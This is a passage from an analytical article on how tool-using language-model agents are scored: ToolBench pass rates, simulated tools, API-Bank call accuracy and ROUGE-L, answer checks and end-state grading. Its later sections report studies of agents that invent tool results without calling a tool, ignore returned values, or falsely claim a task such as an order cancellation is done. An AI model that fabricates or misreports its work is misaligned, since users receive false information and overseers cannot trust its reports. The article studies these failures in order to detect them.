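| Qin and colleagues, ChatGPT judge, 1,100 requests | 71.1% | 64.8% | 6.3 |
| Du and colleagues, GPT-4 judge, 632 requests | 38.9% | 33.5% | 5.4 |
| Guo and colleagues, February 2024, GPT-4 Turbo judge, 765 requests | 69.7% | 68.1% | 1.6 |
| Guo and colleagues, May 2024, newer GPT-4 Turbo judge, 765 requests | 58.5% | 63.0% | −4.5 |

The two StableToolBench results are the most instructive because the same team tested the same two models on the same requests. Over three months, GPT-4's pass rate fell by 11 points and GPT-3.5's by 5. The later results used a newer version of the judge, and the team had probably run the agents again.

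Guo and colleagues give the May scores with a margin of about one point, but they ran each agent once, so that margin covers only repeated grading of the same attempts. With 765 requests, the choice of requests alone gives each score a standard error of nearly two points. GPT-3.5's 4.5-point lead is therefore less than twice the standard error of the difference, assuming the two scores are independent. These tests don't establish which model was better with tree search. The order also depends on the test set. In Du and colleagues' results, GPT-4 leads overall but trails GPT-3.5 on I1-Inst., by 36.5% to 39.1%.

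### Tools that stop working

Everything so far concerns how people score attempts, but the tools themselves also changed after 2023. For a scan of ToolBench's 16,464 APIs, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each one and sorted the responses by keywords:

| Result | APIs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Not available: parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
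| Not available: could not connect | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not available: parameter change | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not available: not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Not available: other | 248 | 1.5% |

Over half of the "not available" cases were parsing errors caused by how the benchmark's own code processed the API documentation, and the team later fixed them. The failures therefore don't mean that more than half of the services had closed. If all the APIs with parsing errors otherwise worked, about 70% of the pool was still usable. Some of the remaining failures may also have been bad calls by GPT-4 Turbo. However, a response with no error keyword counted as a success even if it was useless.

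The team also tried to reproduce the published pass rates on I1-Inst., with the same models and settings:

| Agent | Reported in 2023 | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single line | 41.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, tree search | 54.5% | 53.2% |
| ToolLLaMA, single line | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, tree search | 57.0% | 34.0% |

The paper reports the first of these changes as a fall of 32.5%, but a drop from 41.5 to 35.2 is a fall of 15.2%. A fall of 32.5% would mean a reproduced score of 28.0. The score of 35.2 is probably correct, since the team's three separate single-line runs scored between 31.5% and 37.5%.

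ToolLLaMA with tree search went from slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 to 19 points behind. GPT-3.5's score with tree search hardly changed, but broken tools may still have affected it, because a pass rate can stay level while the agent solves fewer requests. In the six runs above, a pass rate of around 50% with tree search included only about 20 solved answers out of 200.

### Recorded and simulated tools

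StableToolBench keeps the tools from changing by putting a server between the agent and the real services. The server first checks a cache for an earlier call to the same API with the same arguments, and returns the stored response if it finds one. Otherwise, it tries the real service. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples. The server stores whatever comes back, so the next agent to make that call gets the same response.

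Guo and colleagues tested the server by disabling some of the working tools. Scores fell substantially without the server, but when it was used, GPT-4 with tree search scored 69.7% with all tools available and 69.9% with half of them disabled.

The cache covered about 97% of the calls made by agents whose earlier runs had helped to fill it, but only 76% to 78% of the calls made by newer models with tree search. A cache built only from ToolBench's original data covered about 12%. A new agent that phrases its arguments differently therefore gets more of its responses from live services or the simulator than the agents it is compared with do.

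Three annotators compared real and simulated responses from 70 APIs and could not reliably tell which was real. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, a person found 90% consistent with the documentation. But Guo and colleagues wanted responses to be plausible rather than accurate, so if a user asks for today's temperature, any reasonable number will do. When an agent passes by reporting a simulated temperature, this is evidence that it chose a suitable tool and reported the response properly, but not that a user would have learned the real temperature.

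The simulator can also return successful results for calls that should fail, because GPT-4 Turbo is prompted to leave the error field empty and always return useful content. A call with an invented customer number, for example, may return a detailed customer record. The simulator also doesn't receive the agent's earlier calls, so a simulated booking may not appear when the agent looks up the user's bookings, and an id from one response may belong to something else in the next.

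### MirrorAPI

In 2025, Guo and colleagues replaced the general-purpose simulator with MirrorAPI, a small model trained to imitate real services. They collected calls to more than 7,000 APIs on RapidAPI and trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses. They kept about 10,000 real calls that had failed because of missing or wrong parameters, so that the simulator would learn to reject bad calls. For about 44,000 pairs, the training data also included an explanation by OpenAI's o1-preview of how the API probably works.

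BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 100, measure how closely simulated responses match real ones by counting overlapping word sequences. On APIs from its training data, MirrorAPI scored 74 to 86, while GPT-4o scored 10 to 15. On successful calls to APIs outside that data, MirrorAPI's score fell to 35.6, compared with 13.4 for GPT-4o. On failed calls to those APIs, MirrorAPI scored 89.9 and GPT-4o 10.7, which suggests that MirrorAPI had learned to produce realistic parameter errors, whereas GPT-4o tends to make up a successful response.

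A more direct test compares agents' scores with simulated tools to their scores with real ones. Many tools in the original requests no longer existed, so the team wrote new requests and kept the 158 for which every tool worked. Agents scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real tools, and clearly lower when GPT-4o simulated the tools. A poor simulation can therefore lower scores as well as raise them. Because the test included only working tools, it does not show whether MirrorAPI is realistic when services are down. MirrorAPI does not simulate lost connections, although the team notes that they could be added.

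For StableToolBench, they trained a further version of MirrorAPI on the benchmark's cached calls. With this version as the tools and GPT-4o as the judge, the advantage of tree search almost disappeared:

| Model | Single line | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 22.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.9% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 30.9% |

Guo and colleagues think this is because fewer tools fail, so a second attempt has less to repair. If so, part of tree search's gain on the original ToolBench came from working around broken services, which is useful in practice but is a different ability from planning a complicated request. The explanation is plausible but not established. The 2024 server had also replaced missing tools, yet tree search kept an average lead of 7.5 to 16.4 points there, depending on the model. The judge had also changed in the meantime.

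In the same table, ToolLLaMA with tree search has a solvable pass rate on StableToolBench of 46.6% in the 2024 paper and 22.9% in the 2025 paper. Scores can differ this much under the same benchmark name, so comparing a new agent with an old one requires running both on the same version, with the same judge.

### How a call reaches its tool

The code that carries a model's call to a tool can alter the call. Yang, Li and colleagues studied this in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) for agents that run programs through a command line. For example, a model may correctly write `console.log("test")`, but software may strip the quotation marks, so the program receives `console.log(test)` and does something else. In records of real use by developers, they found such changes in 10% of the calls whose content put them at risk of being altered.

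Yang and colleagues then gave several models 135 tasks, each requiring a chain of dependent calls, and varied only the route by which calls reached the tools. When the models sent their arguments directly as structured data, Qwen2.5-72B completed 29 more chains than Hermes-3, another open model. On two routes through PowerShell, a Windows command shell, it completed 2 and 3 fewer than Hermes-3. After they repaired those routes so that calls arrived as written, Qwen2.5-72B completed 5 and 4 more.

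Most of the 29-chain lead did not come back, so altered calls explain only the last few chains of the reversal. The larger loss seems to come from the format, since Qwen2.5-72B was much better than Hermes-3 at filling in structured arguments but only slightly better at writing shell commands. A lead of two or three chains out of 135 is also too small to show that Hermes-3 was better on the PowerShell routes. It is safer to conclude that a large difference between two models can nearly vanish even when the models and tasks stay the same.

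A judge that reads the record of an attempt can't correct for this, because the record contains the call the model wrote, not the one the program received. People labelled 102 failures and attributed 56 of them to the route. A language model that read each record in full attributed none of those 56 to the route, and attributed nearly all the failures to the agent's model.

Missing quotation marks are unlikely to explain ToolBench's scores, because Yang and colleagues used their own tasks and ToolBench's calls go to web services, not through a command shell. But ToolBench has had a similar fault. The 4,247 parsing errors in the 2024 scan arose in the benchmark's own code, and an agent that ran into one would have seen a tool that didn't work. Yang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report how they launch calls and launch them the same way for every model.

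## Call accuracy and response similarity on API-Bank

API-Bank avoids many of these problems because its tools never change and it is scored by ordinary code rather than a language model. Its scores depend on the annotations, because the code compares each call with an annotated call and each reply with an annotated reply. Li and colleagues report the two results separately, as call accuracy and ROUGE-L.

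### How a call earns credit

The evaluation program runs the model's call on freshly reset databases. The call is correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same result. Call accuracy is then:

call accuracy = correct calls / all predicted calls

Because the rule compares effects, the arguments can differ in wording. For example, one of API-Bank's prompts shows a model calculating (5+3)*6 with a calculator tool. If that were the annotated call, `Calculator(formula='6*(3+5)')` would also count, because it returns 48 and changes no database, even though a check that compared the text of the two calls would reject it.

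This tolerance is smaller when a tool stores text. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, the annotated call saves a reminder with the content "sales report". A reminder that reads "send the sales report" would serve the user equally well, but it would fail under the published rule because it stores different text in the database.

The evaluator can also reject a call to a valid alternative tool. According to *RubricRefine*, it first checks that the tool's name matches the annotated name, and only then runs the call and applies checks specific to that tool. In the task about a financial analyst's salary, the annotated path uses GetOccupationSalary. An agent that found the same salary with API-Bank's search engine would get no credit.

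### What happens after a mistake

Call accuracy is a weak measure of how well an agent handles a long chain of calls. Of the 485 turns that involve calls in the test dialogues, 363 need only one. At the Call level, the model also receives the annotated dialogue history, so a mistake in one call doesn't carry over into the next.

In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on their own tasks, in chains of six calls. The model got 57% of calls right when it saw a correct history, but only 18% when it had to build on its own earlier calls.

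Scoring an agent on its own history creates a different problem, because comparing its calls with a fixed reference can count one mistake many times. If an agent looks up the wrong occupation and then correctly passes the resulting salary to the tax calculator, the second call is also marked wrong because it doesn't match the annotated one. In experiments by Noorain and colleagues, none of the 869 calls that followed an error matched the reference.

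They then rescored the same outputs for two models, giving credit for calls that continued correctly from the value the model actually held. With this scoring, an earlier error reduced accuracy by about 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for the other model, rather than by 100%. Recovery was practically impossible in their tasks because the models had no access to the numbers needed to return to the reference path. An API-Bank agent can sometimes recover by repeating a lookup.

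### How ROUGE-L compares replies

ROUGE-L measures how many words a reply shares with the annotated reply in the same order. It finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both replies in that order, with gaps allowed. If this list has *L* words, the usual version of the score is:

- precision = *L* / words in the model's reply
- recall = *L* / words in the annotated reply
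- ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotated reply is "Your meeting is set for 3 pm on Friday", which has nine words. The two replies below also have nine words each, so precision equals recall for both.

| Model's reply | Correct? | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your meeting is set for 5 pm on Friday | No | 8 words | 0.89 |
| I've booked you in on Friday at 3 pm | Yes | 2 words | 0.22 |

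The wrong reply scores four times as high as the correct one because the wrong time makes only one word fail to match. The correct reply contains both "3 pm" and "on Friday", but in the opposite order, so only one of the two phrases counts.

The results from 2023 show how far the two measures can diverge. These are the scores at the Call level, where Lynx is a model that Li and colleagues trained on API-Bank's own training data, starting from Alpaca:

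| Model | Call accuracy | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.66% | 0.369 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.40% | 0.460 |
| Lynx | 49.87% | 0.433 |
| Alpaca | 24.06% | 0.020 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 23.62% | 0.245 |
| GPT-3 | 0.50% | 0.104 |

GPT-4 had the highest call accuracy but a lower ROUGE-L score than GPT-3.5 and Lynx. Its lead over GPT-3.5 in call accuracy is small. Out of 399 calls, GPT-4 got 254 right and GPT-3.5 got 237. The mismatch between call accuracy and ROUGE-L is clearer lower in the table. Alpaca and ChatGLM-6B had almost the same call accuracy, but ChatGLM-6B's ROUGE-L score was 12 times as high. GPT-3 made almost no correct calls, but its ROUGE-L score was five times Alpaca's.

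The mismatch arises partly because the two tests use separate prompts. The prompt for the reply test already includes an API request, so a model can write a good reply even if it would have made the wrong call. Style probably matters too, because a model loses points for phrasing a correct reply differently from the annotators.

Min, Jung and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *GOAT* with a Llama-7B model trained on automatically generated examples of tool use. On the Plan+Retrieve+Call tasks, they report call accuracy of 42.22%, compared with 20.00% for Lynx, but a slightly lower ROUGE-L score (0.317 compared with 0.343). They consider ROUGE less informative because a model can write a fluent reply without making a successful call. In one of their examples, an untrained model left out a required argument, got an error and still recommended films.

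A high ROUGE-L score is therefore weak evidence that a user received correct information. The metric may still help a developer who wants replies in a fixed form check whether a model has learned the annotators' style.

### Inability and failure to follow the format

Li and colleagues sorted three models' errors by type. A dash means they list no figure for that type, and Alpaca's listed errors add up to only 85%.

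| Type of error | Alpaca | Lynx | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 36.77% | 5.29% | – |
| Call in a format the program can't read | 23.65% | 6.88% | 17.86% |
| Tool name differs from the annotated one | 15.93% | 61.38% | – |
| Failed tool search | – | – | 67.86% |
| Call causes a program error | – | 16.40% | – |
| Invalid arguments | 7.96% | 8.47% | 7.14% |
| Missing arguments | 1.17% | 1.59% | 7.14% |

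The 67.86% for failed searches can't be a share of all the model's errors. GPT-4's accuracy implies about 145 wrong calls at the Call level, where there is nothing to search for, and only about 100 errors at the two upper levels. The percentages fit a sample of 28 errors, with 19 failed searches and 5 format errors. The sample may have been larger with the same proportions, but it still covered only part of GPT-4's errors.

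Li and colleagues trace GPT-4's format errors to responses that made several calls at once, which the prompt prohibited and the evaluation program couldn't read. A model that sends two suitable calls together has chosen the right tools but has not followed the instructions. Whether that matters in practice depends on the program that runs the calls. Some benchmarks now test parallel calls as a skill, including the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) includes BFCL's parallel-call categories.

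Failed searches are harder to interpret because the published breakdown doesn't separate their causes. The search tool returned only the tool whose description best matched the model's keywords. The model may have skipped the search or chosen poor keywords, or the search tool may have ranked the wrong tool first.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 struggled partly with the routine of searching before each call. Li and colleagues found no failed searches by Lynx, a much smaller model trained on this routine. GPT-4 also scored 70.00% on the Plan+Retrieve+Call tasks but only 37.04% on the Retrieve+Call tasks, which should be easier. Li and colleagues attribute the higher score to GPT-4's reasoning and planning. A worked example may also have helped, since the prompt they print for Plan+Retrieve+Call shows a search followed by a call, while their general prompt for calls only describes the format.

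Format also explains part of Lynx's gain from training, which evidently taught the model how to submit a call as well as which one to choose. Lynx's call accuracy at the Call level is twice Alpaca's. Alpaca's most common error was making no call, and its second most common was making a call that the program couldn't read. Both types make up a much smaller share of Lynx's errors.

In 61.38% of Lynx's errors, the most common type, the tool name differed from the annotated one. Li and colleagues label this "API hallucination", but their definition covers any mismatch, including tools that Lynx invented, real tools that didn't suit the request and, potentially, valid alternatives. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of errors in which Lynx made up a tool.

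A developer could tell format errors from a lack of ability by scoring the same outputs twice, once with the strict program and once with a program that accepts parallel calls and repairs small format errors. The difference between the two scores would show how much a model could gain without getting better at choosing tools.

### Different scores under the same name

Papers that report an "API-Bank score" measure several different things. Min and colleagues used only the 50 Plan+Retrieve+Call dialogues and added two measures from RestBench. Success is the share of tasks in which the agent fulfils the request, and the correct path rate is the share in which its calls include the reference path in order.

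*HarnessForge* (2026) uses 114 API-Bank tasks and reports three measures. Success requires both the calls and the final response to satisfy the evaluator. "API accuracy" compares the name and arguments of each call with the annotated call. "Path" measures the overlap between the agent's sequence of tool names and the annotated sequence, using the ROUGE-L formula with tool names in place of words.

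The salary task shows how much these measures can differ. Leaving the searches aside, suppose an agent correctly looks up a salary of $100,000 but then enters $10,000 into the tax calculator. It makes no other calls and reports the wrong amount.

| Measure | Result for this attempt |
|---|---|
| Call accuracy, as in Li and colleagues | 50% |
| API accuracy in *HarnessForge* | 50% |
| Overlap of tool names in *HarnessForge* | 100% |
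| Correct path, as in Min and colleagues | Pass |
| Success | Fail |

If the agent had also made one unnecessary call, its path would still have passed, but the overlap of tool names would have fallen to 80%. Neither measure would have detected the missing zero.

The choice of measure can also change which agent ranks first. At one stage of the *HarnessForge* experiments, an agent trained on examples solved 71.05% of the tasks, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 69.30%. The second version scored higher on the overlap of tool names, 76.90% to 75.15%. It solved only two fewer tasks, so these results don't establish which agent was better.

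Even papers that report "accuracy" may count different units. Every Plan+Retrieve+Call score from 2023 is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with marking each of the 50 dialogues right or wrong. The 42.22% that Min and colleagues report can't be a share of 50 dialogues. They describe it as the precision of the agent's calls, which probably means the share of its calls that were correct. Comparing it directly with Lynx's 20.00% is therefore risky. Their finding that the agent completed 38% of the tasks is easier to interpret.

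Other papers move further from the original design. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes the three levels as single calls, simple chains and complex chains, although the original levels also differ in whether the agent must search for its tools. *Bidirectional Semantic Complementary Tool Retrieval for Remote Sensing Agents* (2026) reports an NDCG score of 0.8613 on the top level. NDCG measures how high a search ranks the relevant tools, not whether the agent fills in their arguments correctly.

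### Whether API-Bank still separates models

The most detailed recent scores come from Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, a paper on training models to use tools with reinforcement learning. They compare their method with several others, including that of *ToolRL* (2025). Level 1 is Call and Level 3 is Plan+Retrieve+Call:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.43% | – |
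| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.43% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.69% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 70.68% | 44.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as in *ToolRL* | 74.44% | 35.11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by Liu and colleagues | 76.44% | 62.60% |

Level 1 no longer separates these models well. Their scores span six points, or 24 of 399 calls, and each score has a standard error of just over two points. Scores vary more among smaller models. Without extra training, Qwen2.5 scored 28.32% with 1.5 billion parameters, 59.65% with 3 billion and 70.68% with 7 billion. Scores level off beyond that size, and GPT-4 Turbo is less than two points ahead of the 7-billion-parameter model.

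*RubricRefine* reports even closer scores, with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 all at 72% using the same basic method. Each trial had only about 50 calls, so one call changed the score by about two percentage points. Letting the models write five candidates or revise their calls before running them made little difference, and every combination of model and method scored between 68% and 74%.

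When models of different ability stop at about the same score, the remaining errors may come from the annotations as much as from the models. For example, some dialogues may allow more than one reasonable next call. *RubricRefine* doesn't report whether the four models failed on the same calls, so this is a guess. Manually reviewing the calls that every model gets wrong would test it.

Level 3 scores still differ widely, but the differences don't track general ability closely. Training Qwen2.5-7B with the method from *ToolRL* raised its Level 1 score but lowered its Level 3 score. Liu and colleagues also list results for models trained briefly on examples and then with reinforcement learning. Of these, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 54.20% on Level 3, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.82%. Level 3 scores evidently depend heavily on the details of training, perhaps including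 how well a model has learned the required routine.

The Level 3 percentages fit counts out of 131 calls, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4's 70.00% from 2023, which is probably a percentage of dialogues. The Level 2 (Retrieve+Call) scores in Liu and colleagues' table also seem to use different totals. The scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other reference models fit counts out of 135, while those for the trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B fit counts out of 67. Only one of these totals may include the searches. GPT-4 Turbo's 39.26% and the 65.67% of the model trained by Liu and colleagues are therefore probably results on different sets of calls.

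API-Bank is therefore still useful for checking whether a small model can produce valid calls, and for comparing training methods when one team runs them all the same way. It is a poor way to choose between strong models. The newest general models in these comparisons, o3-mini and GPT-4.1, date from early 2025, so the results don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 would score higher.

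## Correct answers, tool evidence and end states

Someone who asks an agent a question usually wants the right answer and may not care which calls produced it. The correct-answer rate is the share of all tasks with a right final answer, however the agent reached it. Unlike API-Bank's ROUGE-L score, it gives no credit for similar wording. The rate depends heavily on how a benchmark decides that an answer is right.

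### Ways to check an answer

The simplest check is an exact match with a recorded answer. This works for a number or an ID, but agents usually answer in sentences, so graders often search the sentence for the expected text. Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) use this method in part of *EmailBench*, a test of email and calendar assistants. They acknowledge that some of their search patterns appear to cover several wordings but match only their own literal text, so a correct answer can fail.

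Loose matching, by contrast, can pass wrong answers. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined a rule that accepts an answer if it shares an opening phrase, or even one longer word, with a stored reference. The references described the tasks ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") and never contained the answers, so an agent could invent a temperature for Mumbai and pass. Gurram compared the rule with human labels on 100 attempts and found that they agreed no better than chance.

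A fixed answer key also goes out of date when the facts change. API-Bank avoids this by recording its tools' results, and RestBench avoids it by grading the path. Gurram recomputes the answer instead. The study's weather and medical tools are simulators that always return the same result for the same arguments, so a program can work out the right answer at any time. Gurram replayed 10,396 stored calls, and the results matched the originals except for the run dates in forecasts. With a live service, a grader would have to repeat the query at almost the same moment as the agent, or save what the service returned during the attempt.

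Another option is a judge that sees only the request and the answer. In 2025, Guo and colleagues added such a measure to StableToolBench, called Final Answer Completeness. They had three GPT models label 3,714 answers as solved or unsolved, then used the labels to train a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. Two people labelled 77 of the answers. The trained judge agreed with each of them 88.3% of the time, and they agreed with each other 92.2% of the time. Because the sample was so small, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 94%. Guo and colleagues also don't report whether the judge's training data included those 77 answers, which could have raised its agreement rate.

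The measure is about completeness because the labelling instructions require the models to accept any answer that makes a genuine attempt at every part of the request, to assume that the information is accurate, and to object only to severe errors that conflict with common knowledge. An invented but plausible temperature therefore counts as solved, while an apology for a broken weather service counts as unsolved. Completeness scores are correspondingly higher than solvable pass rates. Single-line GPT-4o gets 44.3% for completeness and has a solvable pass rate of 32.0%, and ToolLLaMA gets 37.9% and 22.8%. The two measures use different judges as well as different rules, so the gap is not simply the share of complete but false answers.

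Other checks are often judged against human review, but reviewers also need the right information. Three people labelled Gurram's 100 attempts using only the uninformative references, and were unanimous on 91. Gurram compared their majority verdicts on 85 attempts with those of a program given the results that the correct calls would return, and found 18 disagreements. On review, the tool results supported the program in 16 of these, the people in none, and neither clearly in two. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result, which the people accepted. In another four, the agent had rightly refused, for example because the requested calendar slot was taken, and the people marked the refusal wrong. Only one person conducted this review, but it shows that reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong.

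### Right answers from unsound tool use

Even a perfect answer key leaves out how the agent got its answer. Suppose a customer's account shows two charges of $49.99, called C1 and C2, and the customer asks for the amount of C2. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, use charges like these to explain that a value read from one record is not evidence about another, even if the two happen to match. The agent's tool use is sound here if it looks up the right charge. That gives four combinations:

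| What the agent does | Tool use | Answer | Correct-answer check | Completeness judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up C2, reports $49.99 | Sound | Right | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up C2, reports $94.99 | Sound | Wrong | Fail | Pass |
| Looks up C1, reports $49.99 | Unsound | Right | Pass | Pass |
| Calls no tool, reports $30.00 | Unsound | Wrong | Fail | Pass |

A judge that follows the instructions for Final Answer Completeness should accept all four answers, because each one gives an amount and the judge has no way to check it. A correct-answer check rejects the two wrong amounts but accepts the answer that came from looking up C1. The same mistake would give the customer a wrong amount if the two charges differed, so the pass is weak evidence of how the agent will do on the next request.

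The two wrong answers also need different remedies, but the correct-answer rate counts each as one failure. The agent that reports $94.99 looked up the right record, C2, but copied the amount incorrectly, while the agent that reports $30.00 made no call.

### Skipped, ignored and invented results

*ToolFailBench*, released in July 2026, separates such failures. It has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from the one a model would probably remember. The other 250 come with the same tools but need none. On the tasks that need a tool, an attempt gets one of four labels:

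- Correct, if the agent calls the expected tool and uses what it returns.
- Tool-Skip, if the agent never makes a valid call.
- Result-Ignore, if it makes the call but leaves the returned value out of its answer.
- Output-Fabrication, if it makes the call but adds invented details to the answer.

A fixed set of rules and two language models each assign a label, and the majority label is used. Grok-4.3 did best of the 19 models, with 86.33% correct. It skipped the tool on 11.80% of the tasks, ignored the result on 1.74% and invented details on 0.13%. Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which ignored the result on 30.43% of the tasks. The exact percentages depend on the graders. Grok-4.3 scores 80.67% under the rules alone, partly because they can miss an answer that reports the right value in different words.

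Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored similarly on the tasks that need a tool, at 62.58% and 65.28%. On the 250 tasks that don't need one, Llama-3.1-70B called a tool anyway 77.73% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B never did. A benchmark like ToolBench, in which every request needs a tool, can't distinguish an agent that recognises when it needs one from an agent that always calls one.

These tasks are simpler than most real requests because each has a single user message and the agent can't make further calls after seeing the first results. Because the return values are surprising, ignoring one may not always be a fault. A careful assistant might reasonably question a very unlikely result, although it should still tell the user what the tool returned.

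Gurram measured a more basic failure, in which an agent reports a tool's result without having run any tool. The study, first released in April 2026, tested 13 models with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B fabricated results in none of their attempts, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 38.5%, and Hermes-3, an open model, in 42.5%. These figures are minimums, because Gurram's detection rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

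The program around the models caused much of the problem. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, the program accepted the answer and ended the attempt without running the call, so the model had in effect guessed the result. This explains 462 of the commercial models' 469 attempts without an executed tool call. When Qwen2.5-14B used its built-in format for tool calls, the share of attempts with an executed call rose from 61% to 93.5%. The study's fabrication rates therefore describe models in this particular program, and a developer could remove many of the cases by making the program stop and run each call before it accepts an answer.

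Gurram then graded the same attempts in three ways. The first was the loose word match, and the second was the majority verdict of three language models that saw the answer and the stored reference. The third was a program that checks the whole attempt. It requires the right tools and arguments, the right changes to any stored data, and an answer whose values match what the correct calls return. The results for the six models with 306 gradable attempts each were:

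| Model | Word match | Three judges | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of these attempts, but it scores higher than GPT-4.1 nano on the word match because its invented answers mention the right city or event. The judges also rank it higher. They grade most models harshly but accept many of Gemini's invented answers, because nothing they see would show that the answers are made up.

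Answer checks can also hide the damage from a mistake. In another experiment, Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, and compared each attempt with an undisturbed attempt at the same task. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5% according to the full check. It rose by only 2.5 points according to the three judges, and fell by 3.2 points according to the word match.

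The full check has its own weaknesses. Gurram developed its rules while looking at some of the same data, and it works only because the tools are simulators whose correct results are known. In 360 of the 945 tasks it could grade, the calls in the recorded solution contradicted the request, so Gurram derived the right calls from the request itself. The low scores also reflect a prompt that didn't tell models which parameters each tool takes. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 28.2% to 54.5% when a rerun included this information.

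### Tools, arguments and order

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, report the answer and the path side by side. They built 5,670 requests around 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, the marketplace that also supplied ToolBench. Some requests need several independent calls, such as a hotel search and a flight search. Each of these has a direct version, which states what to look up, and an indirect version, which only hints at it. A user might ask for "hotels with good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score. Other requests need a chain, in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. These are the results for Claude 4:

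| Measure | Direct requests | Indirect requests | Chained requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tools as the reference path | 84.6% | 44.5% | 81.9% |
| Share of the reference tools used | 85.5% | 66.8% | 83.2% |
| Arguments match | 83.9% | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| Correct answer | 90.5% | 51.7% | 81.3% |

Scores are lower on indirect requests than on direct ones mostly because of tool selection. On indirect requests, Claude 4 used only two-thirds of the reference tools, but its arguments still matched 79.4% of the time. The argument score can be higher than the share of tools used only if it leaves out some of the missing calls, so it probably covers only the tools the model chose. The correct-answer rate falls by almost 39 points but doesn't show which step went wrong.

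On direct requests, Claude 4 answered more tasks correctly than it completed with the reference tools. If both rates cover the same tasks, it answered at least 90.5 − 84.6 = 5.9% of them correctly with a different set of tools. For GPT-5 mini on indirect requests, the rates are 38.0% and 15.5%, so the minimum is 22.5%. Some of these answers may have come from memory or luck. But an agent also fails the tool match if it uses an equally good alternative or makes one unnecessary call. He and colleagues removed tools with identical functions to make such alternatives rarer. They describe one agent that was asked about the airport in Zurich and also fetched the codes of every airport, an unnecessary call that doesn't make the answer wrong.

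The tool match ignores arguments, so the separate score for them is necessary. Order is harder to assess from these results, because He and colleagues list it among the things they evaluate but their tables contain no separate score for it. For independent calls, the reference is an unordered set, so any order is acceptable. In a chain, a call in the wrong place usually lacks an input it needs, and the mistake appears as a wrong argument or a wrong answer. Claude 4's lower score for arguments on chained requests fits this, but it could equally come from misreading an earlier result.

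### Checking what changed

A correct-answer rate is less useful when the user wants something done. Suppose a customer with two open orders asks an agent to cancel the older one. The agent gives the expected reply, that it has cancelled the order, but it may have cancelled that order, the newer one, both or neither.

End-state grading settles this by checking the order database. The benchmark starts each attempt with the same data, lets the agent finish, and compares the result with the state a correct solution would produce. τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used test with simulated customer-service conversations, works this way. The method catches false reports of completion, changes to the wrong record, and duplicate or missing changes. It also accepts any route to the right result, so an agent doesn't lose credit for looking things up in an unusual order. Because it examines what the tools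 did, it can detect faults like those Yang and colleagues traced to altered calls.

The comparison is only as reliable as its definition of a correct result. As with API-Bank's reminders, a strict comparison can fail an agent over a harmless difference in wording. In Gurram's study, for example, an agent called an event "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands". Requests such as "find us a free hour next week" have many good outcomes, so a grader has to check conditions, such as whether everyone is free, instead of comparing the calendar with a single reference.

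### Successful calls and unfinished tasks

EmailBench, from September 2026, shows that a model can make nearly all its tool calls without an error and still fail most of its tasks. Singh and colleagues gave eight model configurations 206 office tasks and 46 tools for messages, calendars, contacts and to-do lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 1,170 calls, 99.7% of which completed without an error from the service. It passed 69 of the 206 tasks (33.5%), the best result. Claude Opus 4.1 had the same rate of successful calls and passed 29.6% of the tasks.

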